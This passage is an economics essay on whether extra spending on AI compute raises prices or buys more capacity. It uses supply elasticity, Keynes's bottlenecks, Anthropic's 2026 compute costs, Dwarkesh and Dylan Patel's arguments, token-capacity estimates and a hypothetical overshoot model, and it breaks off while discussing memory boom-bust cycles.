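# Bottlenecks and the supply of AI compute: does extra demand raise prices or deliver more capability?

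## Supply curves, bottlenecks and how spending becomes AI capability

Compute is the computing work that AI chips do to train, experiment on and run AI models. It is among the largest inputs to AI progress. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the industry, estimates that the compute used in AI training runs has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more. How much compute further spending will buy depends on supply, and chips, data centres and power stations all take time to build. Extra demand leads to more compute if producers can readily increase output when buyers offer more money. Otherwise, buyers bid against one another for roughly the same amount and the price goes up.

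Economists have long held that extra spending raises an economy's output when workers and factories are idle, but mostly raises prices near full capacity, when shortages are widespread. Whether the AI industry behaves like an economy near full capacity depends on the shape of its supply curve.

### A lab doubles its budget

Companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. If one of them doubles its compute budget, how much more compute does it get?

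Anthropic came fairly close to running this experiment in the third quarter of 2026. Its spending on compute and infrastructure rose 77.4 per cent in one quarter, to $9.863 billion, according to the prospectus for its stock-market listing, which Cape Fear Advisors (2026) reviewed in *Anthropic, Amended*. About half of that, $5.0 billion, went on compute under short-term commitments, which Anthropic described as costing "significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. Anthropic earned $1.72 of revenue per dollar spent on compute, down from just over $2 the quarter before (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*).

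Anthropic got 77 per cent more compute only if the average price it paid stayed the same. If that price rose by a fifth, it got about 48 per cent more. The fall in revenue per dollar spent is only weak evidence of a higher price. Anthropic also cut its prices to customers, which reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Adding that back raises the ratio only to about 1.78, so the price cuts explain a small part of the fall. A shift of compute towards research, which earns nothing until later, could explain more. Some of the premium on short-term compute may also pay for flexibility rather than reflect scarcity. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX, for example, allow either side to leave on 90 days' notice after an initial period.

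A single lab can get more compute by outbidding another buyer, but this doesn't increase the world's compute. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimated that compute spending grew threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Over a similar period, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about 2.5-fold a year, by the same analyst's count in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Unless the price of compute is climbing steeply, labs that grow at those rates are also taking a larger share of the computing power shipped.

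### Supply curves and elasticity

A supply curve shows how much sellers would provide at each price, other things held fixed. It is usually drawn with price on the vertical axis and quantity on the horizontal one, so a steep curve means that even a large rise in price brings little extra supply.

Economists measure this with the supply elasticity, the percentage rise in quantity supplied when the price rises by 1 per cent. INOMICS's *Economics Terms A-Z* uses the Greek letter η (eta) for it. If a 1 per cent price rise leads suppliers to produce 0.25 per cent more chips, η is 0.25 and the supply curve is steep. If they produce 4 per cent more, η is 4 and the curve is nearly flat. At η = 0 the curve is vertical, and raising the price does not increase the quantity supplied.

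Supply elasticity depends on time more than anything else. A textbook chapter, *The Elasticity of Supply*, gives the example of aged Scotch whisky. If its price jumps today, distillers need at least ten years before they can sell more of it. Another chapter, *The Price Elasticity of Supply*, uses flu vaccine, where a producer needs several years to enlarge a plant. The whisky chapter also lists factors that make supply less elastic, and two of them apply directly to AI. Supply to the whole world is less elastic than supply to one locality, because a local buyer, like a single lab, can draw goods away from other places and the world as a whole cannot. Supply is also less elastic where an industry buys a large share of the market for its own inputs, because its expansion then pushes up its own costs.

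Sellers may supply more because the price has risen, which economists call a movement along the supply curve. They may also supply more at the same price because they have better chips or new factories, which is a shift of the curve itself. The chips of the past decade show how large these shifts can be. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), Nvidia's leading AI chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, but the later chip, the H100, does seventeen times as much computation per dollar. The price of a given amount of computing therefore fell by about 94 per cent, even though the price of a chip rose.

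This is why the price of a chip is a poor guide, and why analysts count computing power in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a newer chip with three times that computing power counts as three. The rental price, the cost of renting one AI chip for an hour, needs the same adjustment to be comparable across chip generations.

Whether a new factory counts as a shift of the supply curve or a movement along it depends on the period the curve covers. Suppose a chipmaker builds a plant because prices are high. When the plant opens, it shifts a one-month supply curve, but it is a movement along a ten-year curve because the high price led the chipmaker to build it. A value of η therefore means little without a stated period.

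### Aggregate supply and Keynes's bottlenecks

Aggregate supply is the relationship between an economy's overall price level and its total output. Kling's *Aggregate Supply* describes a common version of the curve, which has three stretches. Deep in a recession, extra demand puts idle resources to work and prices hardly move. In a growing economy short of full employment, output and prices both rise. At full employment, output cannot rise further, so extra demand mainly raises prices. Textbooks such as *Keynes’ Law and Say’s Law in the AD/AS Model* call the flat first stretch the Keynesian zone.

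The name refers to the British economist John Maynard Keynes, and the idea of a supply curve that bends because of shortages goes back to his book *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936). He began with a deliberately simple case in which all idle resources are interchangeable and workers accept the going wage as long as some of them are unemployed. Extra spending then raises employment without raising prices until the last idle worker has a job. After that it raises only prices, so the curve is flat up to full employment and vertical from there.

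Keynes then dropped the assumption that resources are interchangeable. A surplus of bricklayers does not relieve a shortage of machinists, so some goods reach the limit of their supply while plenty of capacity lies idle elsewhere. As output grows, "a series of 'bottle-necks' will be successively reached". At each one, the price of the scarce good has to rise until some buyers switch to something else. The right angle in the supply curve becomes a gradual bend, and the prices of particular goods rise sharply well before the whole economy reaches full capacity. Keynes saw no definite point at which inflation starts, short of the extreme case in which extra demand adds no output.

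Today, "bottleneck" means an input whose supply cannot grow quickly, so it limits the output of everything that needs it. In 2025, computer memory behaved much as Keynes described. The companies that make memory for AI chips also make it for phones, cars and game consoles, and AI demand raised prices in all those industries.

Keynes added that supply becomes much more elastic once there is enough time for the stock of equipment to change. A large and unforeseen rise in demand therefore goes into prices "to a greater extent at first than subsequently". In the preceding chapter, he explained that output responds almost in proportion to spending while sellers have spare stocks at every stage of production. The response weakens when those stocks run out, then recovers as fresh supply works its way through from the early stages. How long the recovery takes depends on the period of production,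 which Keynes defined as the notice that producers need before they can respond in full. This is very close to what the AI industry calls lead time, the delay between ordering capacity and being able to use it. In the meantime, the gain from higher prices goes to whoever happens to hold nearly finished goods. A company with installed, powered chips to rent in 2026 was in that position.

Comparing AI to a whole economy is imperfect because aggregate supply works differently from an industry's supply. As Kling explains, if all prices and costs rose together, firms would have no reason to change their output, and many economists think the aggregate curve slopes upwards because wages lag behind prices. When compute becomes more expensive relative to other things, suppliers can hire engineers and buy silicon and electricity away from other industries, whereas an economy at full employment has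 no other industries to draw on. That is a reason to expect AI's supply curve to be flatter than the steep part of the textbook aggregate curve. How much flatter depends on the size of the industry. AI capital spending (capex), meaning what firms spend on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment, is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI judges that a real acceleration from there would require dramatic changes in the economy.

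### The spending rule

A short piece of algebra links the slope of the curve to what a bigger budget buys. Let Q be the quantity of compute supplied over some period, say in H100-equivalent hours, and P the price per hour. If the elasticity η is the same all along the curve, the supply curve is

Q = B · P^η

where B stands for everything that shifts the curve: the quality of chips, the number of factories, the power available. Total spending E is price times quantity:

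E = P · Q

So P = E/Q. Putting that into the supply curve gives Q = B · (E/Q)^η, and collecting the Q terms gives Q^(1+η) = B · E^η. Hence

Q = B^(1/(1+η)) · E^(η/(1+η))

and, dividing spending by quantity,

P = (E/B)^(1/(1+η))

Now hold B fixed and double E. Quantity rises by a factor of 2^(η/(1+η)), and price by 2^(1/(1+η)).

| Supply elasticity (η) | Quantity after spending doubles | Price after spending doubles |
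|---|---|---|
| 0 (vertical curve) | 1.00 times | 2.00 times |
| 0.25 | 1.15 times | 1.74 times |
| 1 | 1.41 times | 1.41 times |
| 4 | 1.74 times | 1.15 times |
| Unlimited (flat curve) | 2.00 times | 1.00 times |

With a supply elasticity (η) of 0.25, doubling spending buys 15 per cent more compute and raises its price by 74 per cent. With an elasticity of 4, these percentages are reversed. In both cases, the factors by which price and quantity rise multiply to two because spending has doubled. Keynes stated in 1936 that the elasticities of price and output with respect to spending add up to one, so any part of the extra spending that does not raise output raises the price. Here, the price elasticity is 1/(1+η) and the output elasticity is η/(1+η).

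Where supply is steep, quantity grows mostly through better chips and new factories, and extra spending adds little. Doubling B with spending fixed multiplies quantity by 1.74 when supply is steep (η = 0.25), but by only 1.15 when it is flatter (η = 4).

In the price formula, price depends only on the ratio of spending to B. If both double, quantity doubles and the price stays the same, whatever the elasticity. If spending quadruples while B doubles, the price rises by a factor of 1.74 when η is 0.25 and 1.15 when η is 4, and quantity rises by a factor of 2.3 or 3.5. So a market where spending soars and prices stay level could still have a very steep supply curve, provided that B grows as fast as spending. To estimate the slope from historical data, an economist has to separate the growth that higher prices caused from the growth that would have happened anyway.

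The rule also makes three important simplifications. It treats η as constant, whereas Keynes's bottlenecks imply that it falls as output nears capacity. It treats B as given, though today's spending pays for the factories that will raise B later. And it charges every buyer the same price for every hour, but labs don't buy compute that way. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* reports that OpenAI rents most of its compute on long-term contracts. If buyers keep all of today's compute at the old price and pay the new price only for additional compute, then with η at 0.25, doubling the total budget buys about 32 per cent more compute instead of 15, because suppliers don't get the higher price on the hours they already sell. But the price of the last hour roughly triples. This resembles Anthropic's quarter, with cheap compute under old contracts and expensive compute at the margin. In such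 a market, the average price understates how tight supply has become.

### From money to capability

Turning a budget into a capable model takes several steps, and the first, raising the money, may be the easiest. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concluded from Anthropic's plans that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth at the frontier. Anthropic is slightly more cautious in its own filing. About $213.8 billion of its roughly $895.4 billion in future commitments depends on conditions, such as a supplier's ability to raise money, or comes with rights to terminate. The company also warned investors that contracted capacity could arrive late or not at all if suppliers lost access to credit.

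Manufacturers then have to turn the money into chips. They cut the calculating parts from logic wafers, which are discs of silicon. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a type of stacked memory, sits beside those parts and feeds them data quickly. Advanced packaging joins the two into one AI chip. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes nearly all leading AI chips, calls its packaging process CoWoS. Each stage has its own suppliers and machines, so output "scales only as fast as the slowest link", according to Epoch AI.

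Finished chips sit in warehouses until there is a data centre with enough electricity to run them. One chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, so a million of them need about a gigawatt before cooling, roughly the output of a large power station.

A lab divides the compute from its installed and powered chips between research, training new models, and inference, which means running a trained model to answer users or do tasks. The amount of useful work per unit of compute can also change. Inference capacity for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year in which compute capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Researchers also make algorithmic progress, finding ways to get the same AI performance from less compute. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by those gains. If a lab's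 chips give it 1.15 times the compute, and its researchers halve the compute that a given result needs, its effective compute is 2.3 times what it was. Algorithmic progress can therefore offset some or all of the limit that a steep supply curve for chips puts on capability.

The slope can differ at every link, and there is a simple way to combine the slopes of the physical ones. Assume that each unit of compute needs its inputs in fixed proportions and sells for what the inputs cost. To make 1 per cent more compute, the industry needs 1 per cent more of each input. That raises the price of an input with elasticity η₁ by 1/η₁ per cent, and the price of compute by that figure times the input's share of total cost, s₁. Adding up over all inputs:

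1/η = s₁/η₁ + s₂/η₂ + …

In an invented example, memory makes up a quarter of the cost of compute and has a supply elasticity of 0.25, while everything else has an elasticity of 4. The overall elasticity is about 0.84, much closer to memory's than its share of the cost would suggest. Doubling total spending then buys about 1.31 times the compute. The price of memory nearly triples, while the price of everything else rises 7 per cent. The shortage would therefore look severe in memory prices but almost absent in the prices of everything else.

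An input's share of total cost also matters. A cheap part can triple in price without adding much to the bill, so buyers who badly want compute will pay, and the higher price draws out whatever extra supply exists. But if an input's supply elasticity is zero, its share makes no difference, because output can't grow beyond what the fixed supply allows.

All of these slopes also depend on the length of time allowed. Within a month, the world has only the chips already installed, and a higher price can do little more than bring older machines back into use and move compute between customers. Over a year or two, factories and building sites already under way can deliver more. Over a decade, companies can build new chip plants and power stations, and nearly every limit that looked fixed at the start can change. Anthropic, for example, is buying compute for both immediate and later use. It paid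 extra for $5.0 billion of compute it could use at once, and in late October 2026 it announced a lease on $63 billion of Broadcom chips, with deliveries starting in 2027. The company expects to replace the expensive short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as data centres dedicated to its use open.

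## The view that supply is steep and extra demand mostly raises prices

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers and economists, expects compute in general to get a lot more expensive, whereas Anthropic expects its own compute to get cheaper. In July 2026 he argued that a chip can bring in more money when it runs a better model, and that this earning power is growing much faster than the number of chips, so buyers will bid up the price of compute.

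### Revenue grows tenfold, compute threefold

Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold in a year, and Patel expected it to end 2026 at a yearly rate of $100 billion to $150 billion. A leading lab's compute grows only about threefold a year. If both trends last another year, Anthropic would have revenue of around $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, with about three times the chips it had a year earlier. Patel saw no deep reason why the revenue trend had to continue, but he asked what would have to be true if it did.

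A little algebra shows the possibilities. Let R be a lab's revenue, K its total compute, s the share of that compute it spends on inference, P the price of a unit of compute, and m its gross margin, the part of revenue left after it pays for inference. The inference bill is s·K·P, and it equals (1 − m)·R. So

R = s · K · P / (1 − m)

If R rises tenfold and K threefold, the other terms have to supply a factor of about 3.3 between them.

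Most of that rise over the past year came from higher margins. Patel put Anthropic's margin at 40 per cent in 2025 and probably above 80 per cent in 2026 for its Fable models, which takes revenue per dollar of cost, 1/(1 − m), from 1.7 to 5. Margins can't provide the same increase again, because a further 3.3-fold rise would need a margin of about 94 per cent, and Patel said margins in the mid-90s sounded "quite crazy to me."

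The inference share can rise even less. He thought it had gone from about a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 to half or more. Raising it from half to all of compute spending would only double revenue, and the lab would have to stop training and research. The remaining factor is the price of compute, which would have to rise by about two-thirds in a year if margins reached 90 per cent and the inference share stayed the same. If margins stayed at 80 per cent, the price would have to more than triple.

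These calculations imply nothing about prices unless revenue keeps growing at that pace, and its growth has slowed. Nolan reported that Anthropic's revenue rose 47 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, after rising 144 per cent the quarter before. Growth of 47 per cent a quarter compounds to 4.7-fold a year. If compute grows threefold, the gap shrinks from a factor of 3.3 to 1.6, and a rise in margin from 80 to 87 per cent would close it with no change in the price of compute. But Anthropic's compute bill rose faster than its revenue that quarter, and about half of it went on short-term compute at a premium, which fits Patel's conclusion better than his premise.

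### Why compute can't simply grow faster

The bookkeeping also assumes that compute grows threefold regardless of price. If higher prices led to many more chips, K would rise more and P would rise less. Suppose that spending on compute rises tenfold in a year while better chips and new factories triple B, the term in the spending rule for everything that shifts the supply curve. With a supply elasticity of 0.25, the price rises 2.6-fold and quantity 3.8-fold. With an elasticity of 4, the price rises 1.3-fold and quantity nearly eightfold. Patel's argument requires an elasticity close to 0.25.

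His evidence is a breakdown of the threefold growth into factors that multiply together:

1.4 × 1.2 × 1.8 ≈ 3

The 1.4 comes from Moore's law, the long-running trend towards fitting more transistors onto a chip. The 1.2 comes from new chip factories. Patel expects a shortage of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon, to hold that number down until at least 2030. The 1.8 comes from using advanced wafers for AI chips instead of phones and other devices.

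More than half of the growth comes from that last factor, AI's rising share of production, which cannot exceed 100 per cent. Patel expected AI's share of TSMC's 3-nanometre production to rise from 60 per cent to 86 per cent by the end of 2027. Another year of 1.8-fold growth from 60 per cent would take it to 108 per cent. Going from 86 per cent to 100 per cent would add only 1.16-fold growth. After that, all growth has to come from better chips and new factories, which together give about 1.7-fold a year.

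The same breakdown implies that supply has been fairly elastic until now. AI companies got those wafers by "simply outbidding" other industries, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. Their spending did buy more compute, but it left fewer wafers for phones. Patel argues that the supply curve is about to steepen, much as Keynes described. CNAS thinks this has already happened for some inputs, because long contracts lock up so much wafer and memory capacity that more is "unavailable at any price".

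The 1.4 is the figure most open to dispute. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis (and no relation to Dwarkesh Patel), says in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* (2026) that Nvidia triples or quadruples the performance of its chips every two years. That is 1.7- to 2-fold a year, though some of the gain comes from putting more silicon into each chip, which uses up wafers. If the true gain per wafer were 1.8, compute would still grow about 2.2-fold a year after AI had run out of wafers to take.

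In an August conversation with Dylan Patel, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel himself asked why nobody would build more chip factories, given the incentives. He estimated that about $6 billion of investment in a factory yields enough chips for a gigawatt of new compute every year, and that each gigawatt brings in around $100 billion of AI revenue a year. On those figures, the $6 billion leads to more than $1 trillion of revenue over five years.

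Dylan Patel answered that they will, but slowly, because the signal has to travel down a long chain of suppliers. Carl Zeiss, which makes the mirrors for EUV machines, had only recently accepted that it needed to make enough for 100 machines a year by the end of the decade. Patel did not expect the AI industry to pay for a much bigger expansion from 2026 to 2028. His steep supply curve therefore covers roughly three years, and the curve over a longer period could be much flatter.

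Dylan Patel also roughly estimated what the labs would have to pay to outbid other buyers in the meantime. Compute costs about $10 million to $15 million per megawatt a year. He thinks OpenAI and Anthropic would have to pay $25 million to $50 million to hold about 70 per cent of the world's compute in 2028. But he expects most compute to sell for less than $20 million at the end of 2027. Most builders need a signed customer before they can borrow, so they commit to a price before the capacity exists. SpaceX built first and sold afterwards, and could charge $25 million or more.

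### How high the price could go

A steep supply curve allows a large price rise, but the size of the rise depends on what buyers can earn from a chip. If Nvidia could make unlimited quantities of its newest chip, an old one would be worth only what it cost to get the same performance from the new one. Dylan Patel calculated that, on that basis, an H100 that rented for $2 an hour in 2024 would rent for about $1 in 2026. But he had seen labs sign contracts at as much as $2.40. When chips are scarce, he argued, the price depends on "what is the value I can derive out of this chip today".

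Dwarkesh Patel applied this argument to an extreme case. He argued that if an AI system could do a human software engineer's job on a single H100-equivalent, that chip "should rent for over $250k a year" at engineers' current pay. This is about $28.50 an hour, or fifteen times the spot price when he was writing.

That number is better treated as a ceiling than a forecast, because a chip's price can be well below its value to its best user. According to Dylan Patel, Anthropic earned as much as $50 million per megawatt on compute that cost $10 million to $15 million. A lab that earns far more from a chip than anyone else only has to pay slightly more than the next bidder would. The next bidder may be a small company running a free Chinese model, and Patel thinks almost anyone can make money that way at current prices. For rents to approach $250,000, several buyers would need models good enough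 to earn that much from a chip.

The value of the work should also fall as more chips do it. Patel considered this objection and compared AI workers to skilled immigrants, who according to most economists don't lower wages in the long run. But immigrants spend their wages, and they arrive gradually, while AI could arrive much faster. The world has roughly 30 million software engineers, and in May 2026 it had about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). After one more year of threefold growth, there would be two chips for every engineer. Renting them all at $250,000 each per year would cost $15 trillion a year, twice what the world's software engineers would earn if they were all paid American salaries.

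Most of those chips would have to do other work, and much of the world's work can't be sped up the way programming can. Software can be built and used entirely on computers, but a drug has to be tested in people. Suppose designing a drug takes two years and testing it takes eight. AI that did the design instantly and perfectly would shorten the process by a fifth, and more compute would add nothing until someone ran trials faster. A chip that replaced a well-paid chemist might then be worth much less than the chemist's salary.

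The objection seriously weakens the $250,000 figure. It weakens the claim that prices will rise less, because rent depends on the least valuable job that still needs a chip, and that job doesn't have to be worth an engineer's salary. A chip that earned its owner $50,000 a year would still rent for three times the July spot price. And if software, law, finance and other desk work could use all the chips for a few years, slow drug trials wouldn't affect the rent.

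Expensive compute might also let the best labs charge more. Under the Alchian–Allen effect, adding the same cost to two goods makes the better one relatively cheaper. If two models each use $1 of compute on a task and the better one has a $1 markup, it costs twice as much as its rival. If the compute cost rises to $10, the better model costs only 10 per cent more, and customers have less reason to settle for the worse one. But this works only if both models need about the same amount of compute. If the better model costs twice as much because it needs twice the compute, it will still cost twice as much when compute prices rise.

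### Counting the world's tokens

Dwarkesh Patel inferred scarcity from revenue. Another way to look for it is to compare how much AI output the world's chips could produce with how much people want. The usual unit of output is the token, a word or part of a word.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) supposes that all the Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, about 3.4 million, ran only Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. These chips sit in racks of 72. A rack first processes the whole prompt at once, which keeps the calculating parts of the chips busy, so calculation speed limits how fast it can read prompts. It then writes the answer one token at a time, and for every token it has to read the entire model, about 500 gigabytes, from memory, so memory speed limits how fast it can write answers.

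Take a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000. A rack needs about 1.5 milliseconds of calculation per user, plus 869 milliseconds of data movement for the whole group and a further 0.5 per user. The calculating and the data movement can overlap, so a rack serving B users together takes

t = max(1.5·B, 869 + 0.5·B) milliseconds

Up to 869 users, moving data takes longer than calculation. Each extra user adds only half a millisecond, so bigger groups are more efficient. Beyond that, calculation limits output, which levels off at 1,000 tokens every 1.5 milliseconds, or nearly 670,000 a second. Output is much lower in real systems. The researchers fitted a more detailed version of the model to 111 test runs and concluded that chips achieve about 65 per cent of their rated calculating speed and 30 per cent of their memory speed, which reduces output to about 400,000 tokens a second per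 GB200 rack.

The estimated capacity of all the racks together was 20 billion output tokens a second with 8,000-token prompts, 6 billion with 25,000-token prompts and 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. Long prompts matter because AI agents that write software have to reread a great deal of code. Epoch AI expected this capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year.

Demand is harder to measure. Google said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second, and the research newsletter Exponential View put the total for all providers at about 5 billion. Both figures were growing roughly tenfold a year. The researchers also estimated demand if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as much as heavy users at Meta and Apple, some of whom may spend $300 a day on tokens. They got 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second.

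The crunch is either already here or some years away, depending on the proxy. The 5 billion figure includes prompts as well as answers. It comes to about 570 million output tokens under the method Epoch AI used to convert Google's figure, and the chips could produce 35 times as many with short prompts. If demand grows tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, demand would catch up in a little over three years. But if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it like Apple's heaviest users, with the longest prompts, demand would already be eight times supply.

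The tenfold growth rate is also shaky. The argument depends on demand at a fixed price and model size, and the token counts hold neither fixed. GPT-4o launched at a quarter to a sixth of GPT-4's price, so some of the growth in tokens comes from customers responding to lower prices. Some also comes from small models that use little compute, and Epoch AI doesn't know how much. The supply estimate has errors in both directions because it leaves out about 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power and assumes that nobody uses the remaining chips for training or research. Li's later estimate of growth in capacity for AI agents, 4.6-fold, is also higher than 3.4-fold. Demand has probably grown faster than supply at constant prices, but any estimate of the gap is close to a guess.

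### Predictions and tests

If supply is steep, more spending should raise the rent on a fixed amount of computing power, and old chips should hold their value even as better ones arrive. After 2027, growth in the world's compute should also fall towards 1.7-fold a year, however much buyers offer. Patel would be wrong if higher prices were followed by compute growth well above threefold a year, or if rents fell for a long time while demand kept growing rapidly.

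By May 2026, memory cost six times as much as a year earlier, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI value capture*, but TSMC and Nvidia had hardly raised their prices. The supply curve could still be steep, since a company can ration its customers instead of charging what they would pay.

Evidence from November fits this view less well. In *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*, The Information reported a sudden excess of supply. It said multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's best chips had fallen 30 to 40 per cent within weeks, a figure relayed by the Chinese news agency 财联社 in *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026). SemiAnalysis measured a smaller fall of 10 per cent for the month, according to 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents out compute, said rents on large clusters with fast connections were still rising.

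One cause was a change in US export rules, which left about 300 megawatts meant for overseas customers in need of new tenants. That is about 1 per cent of the 30 gigawatts that Dylan Patel expects the world to add in 2026. New capacity due in 2027 and higher borrowing costs also pushed rents down. When supply is steep, prices both rise and fall sharply, so a sharp fall doesn't prove that supply is elastic. But it is evidence against the forecast that demand will keep outpacing supply.

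Traders seem to expect cheaper compute as well. *The Shape of Compute Curve*, from MBI Deep Dives, discusses the claim that compute for immediate use costs more than compute for future delivery, a pattern known as backwardation. Anyone who shared Patel's view would pay a premium for delivery in 2028. But part of the discount may reflect the better chips that buyers expect by then, which is compatible with scarcity.

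Patel limits his claim to the current period. He thinks robots will eventually turn sand and copper into computers, and the price will fall to little more than the cost of materials and tools. He also recalls that the biologist Paul Ehrlich lost a bet with the economist Julian Simon that metals would get scarcer, but he thinks the supply of compute is much less elastic than the supply of metals.

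### Price and capability

Much of this argument concerns only price, since bidding over a fixed supply doesn't reduce the number of chips. In Patel's account, rents rise because models become more capable.

The claim about wafers, by contrast, concerns the quantity of compute. If AI compute tripled every year, the world would have 27 times as much after three years, compared with about five times as much at 1.7-fold annual growth. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Epoch AI expects slower growth in compute to slow AI progress, because the two have been closely linked. Frontier labs could put this off by taking a larger share of the world's chips, but only until they had most of them.

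Scarcity can also slow capability gains by changing how labs use their chips. CNAS warned that a lab short of compute may have to train smaller models or cut research to serve its customers. If a lab triples its compute while inference rises from 40 to 60 per cent of the total, the compute left for research and training only doubles. If inference instead falls to 30 per cent, the compute left grows 3.5-fold.

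Dylan Patel believes that inference's share of compute is already falling, because the labs expect to earn more from research than from selling more tokens today. He infers this from Anthropic, which kept adding compute every month while its monthly revenue gains levelled off, so he thinks more of the new compute must have gone to research. But price cuts or weaker demand could also have slowed revenue, and Anthropic cut its prices in the third quarter.

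## The view that supply catches up with demand, and can overshoot

On this view, compute will become cheap much sooner than Dwarkesh Patel expects, and without the robots he thinks are necessary. High prices make it profitable to build factories, launch rival products and redesign systems to use less of the scarce inputs. These responses take time, so the supply curve is steep over months but much flatter over years. Nobody coordinates them, so they can also overshoot and turn a shortage into a glut.

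### How a high price brings more supply

The quickest response to extra demand is to take inputs from other industries, as AI companies did with phone makers' wafers and have since done with memory. Phones and computers use standard DRAM, which comes from the same factories as HBM, and by 2026 AI accounted for most of the demand for DRAM, according to CNAS. Analysts expected the memory shortage to shrink the PC market by 11 per cent and the smartphone market by 13 per cent in 2026. This response is limited. It is also wasteful, because a gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of standard DRAM.

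A chip factory takes two to four years to build, but some parts of the supply chain have already caught up a good deal. Advanced packaging was the tightest limit on AI chips in 2023, and TSMC then expanded it so much that by 2026 memory and logic wafers were the bigger problems. A packaging shortage still reportedly led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip output from four million to three million.

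Existing factories also produce more as their engineers gain experience. A new manufacturing process starts with many faulty chips, and the share of good ones rises as engineers find the causes. *The Chicken Game and the Amplified Semiconductor Cycle* (Lee, 2015) gives the example of a 4-megabit DRAM chip whose price fell from about $40 to about $2 within four years of the start of mass production. Manufacturers can also print smaller circuits and so cut more chips from each wafer. One such step in the late 2000s raised DRAM output per wafer by about 30 per cent, and refinements added another 20 per cent, for a combined gain of 56 per cent. These improvements are now weakest in memory, where the current shortage is worst, because memory density has stalled over the past decade.

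High profits attract competitors too. The big cloud companies dislike paying Nvidia's margins and are all working on their own chips, according to David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia (*The AI Supply Chain Tug of War*). Anthropic already uses Google's TPU chips. Rival designs can push down Nvidia's prices, but they add little compute if TSMC has to make them from the same limited supply of wafers. More wafers would have to come from another manufacturer, such as Samsung or Intel. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* explains that chip designers rarely switch because getting a chip to work on a new process takes years, and a failed product would cost them far more than they could save on wafers. Entry looks more likely in memory, where analysts expect a surge in Chinese production by 2028, according to TechRadar's *Chinese chipmaker could hugely ramp up RAM production in 2028*.

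Buyers can also redesign their systems to use less of a scarce component. When fast flash storage reached $150 a terabyte, cloud companies moved bulk data to slower hard disks, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz. Western Digital and Seagate then sold out their entire 2026 production of data-centre disks, so part of the shortage moved there. AI chips, by contrast, have used more HBM in every generation.

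### Three years of orders

A simple hypothetical market shows how these responses can overshoot. Suppose supplying a unit of compute costs $1, including a normal profit. Buyers spend $100 a year, capacity is 100 units and the price is $1. Then buyers double their spending to $200 and keep it there. The price jumps to $2 and will return to $1 when capacity reaches 200 units.

Investors look only at today's price. For every 10 per cent that the price is above $1, bold investors order factories equal to 4 per cent of existing capacity, and cautious investors order half as much. Every factory opens three years after it is ordered.

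| Year | Capacity, bold investors | Price | Capacity, cautious investors | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 100 | $2.00 | 100 | $2.00 |
| 4 | 140 | $1.43 | 120 | $1.67 |
| 5 | 180 | $1.11 | 140 | $1.43 |
| 6 | 220 | $0.91 | 160 | $1.25 |
| 7 | 244 | $0.82 | 176 | $1.14 |
| 8 | 252 | $0.79 | 188 | $1.06 |

The bold investors order 40 units in year 1. Nothing has opened by year 2 or year 3, so the price is still $2 and they order another 40 each time. By year 5 the shortage is nearly over, but 72 more units are on the way. Capacity ends up 26 per cent too high and the price 21 per cent below cost. The price stays there because the factories already exist, and their owners will run them as long as it covers materials and wages.

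The bold investors went wrong by ignoring the factories already under construction. If they had worked out each year what the price would be once those factories opened, they would have ordered 40 units, then 24, then about 14, and capacity would have approached 200 without passing it.

In the bold investors' market, the supply elasticity measured from the starting point is zero in year 3, 0.9 in year 4 and 5.6 in year 5. Someone who measured only the first three years would conclude that higher prices bring no extra supply.

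Rising demand can rescue investors who build too much. If buyers' spending started growing by 8 per cent a year in year 8, they would absorb the surplus in three years, or in four months if spending doubled every year. An AI glut would therefore probably require both too many factories and a sharp slowdown in spending.

### Booms and busts in memory

The memory industry has swung between shortage and oversupply since the 1970s. *A simple guide to semiconductor memory boom-bust cycles* (Kerekes, 2016) compares this to the hog cycle, in which farmers breed more pigs when pork is expensive and then all sell them at the same time.

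Lee's study covers the most destructive of these swings. In 2005 DRAM prices were falling, so Samsung moved some production to flash memory, which Apple needed for the iPod Nano. PC sales in 2006 beat forecasts and DRAM ran short. By the end of the year, the main manufacturers were earning operating margins of 12 to 43 per cent. These companies expected Microsoft's new Windows Vista to at least double the memory in each PC, and borrowing was easy. Taiwan's financial sector alone lent or invested about $25 billion in the island's DRAM makers.

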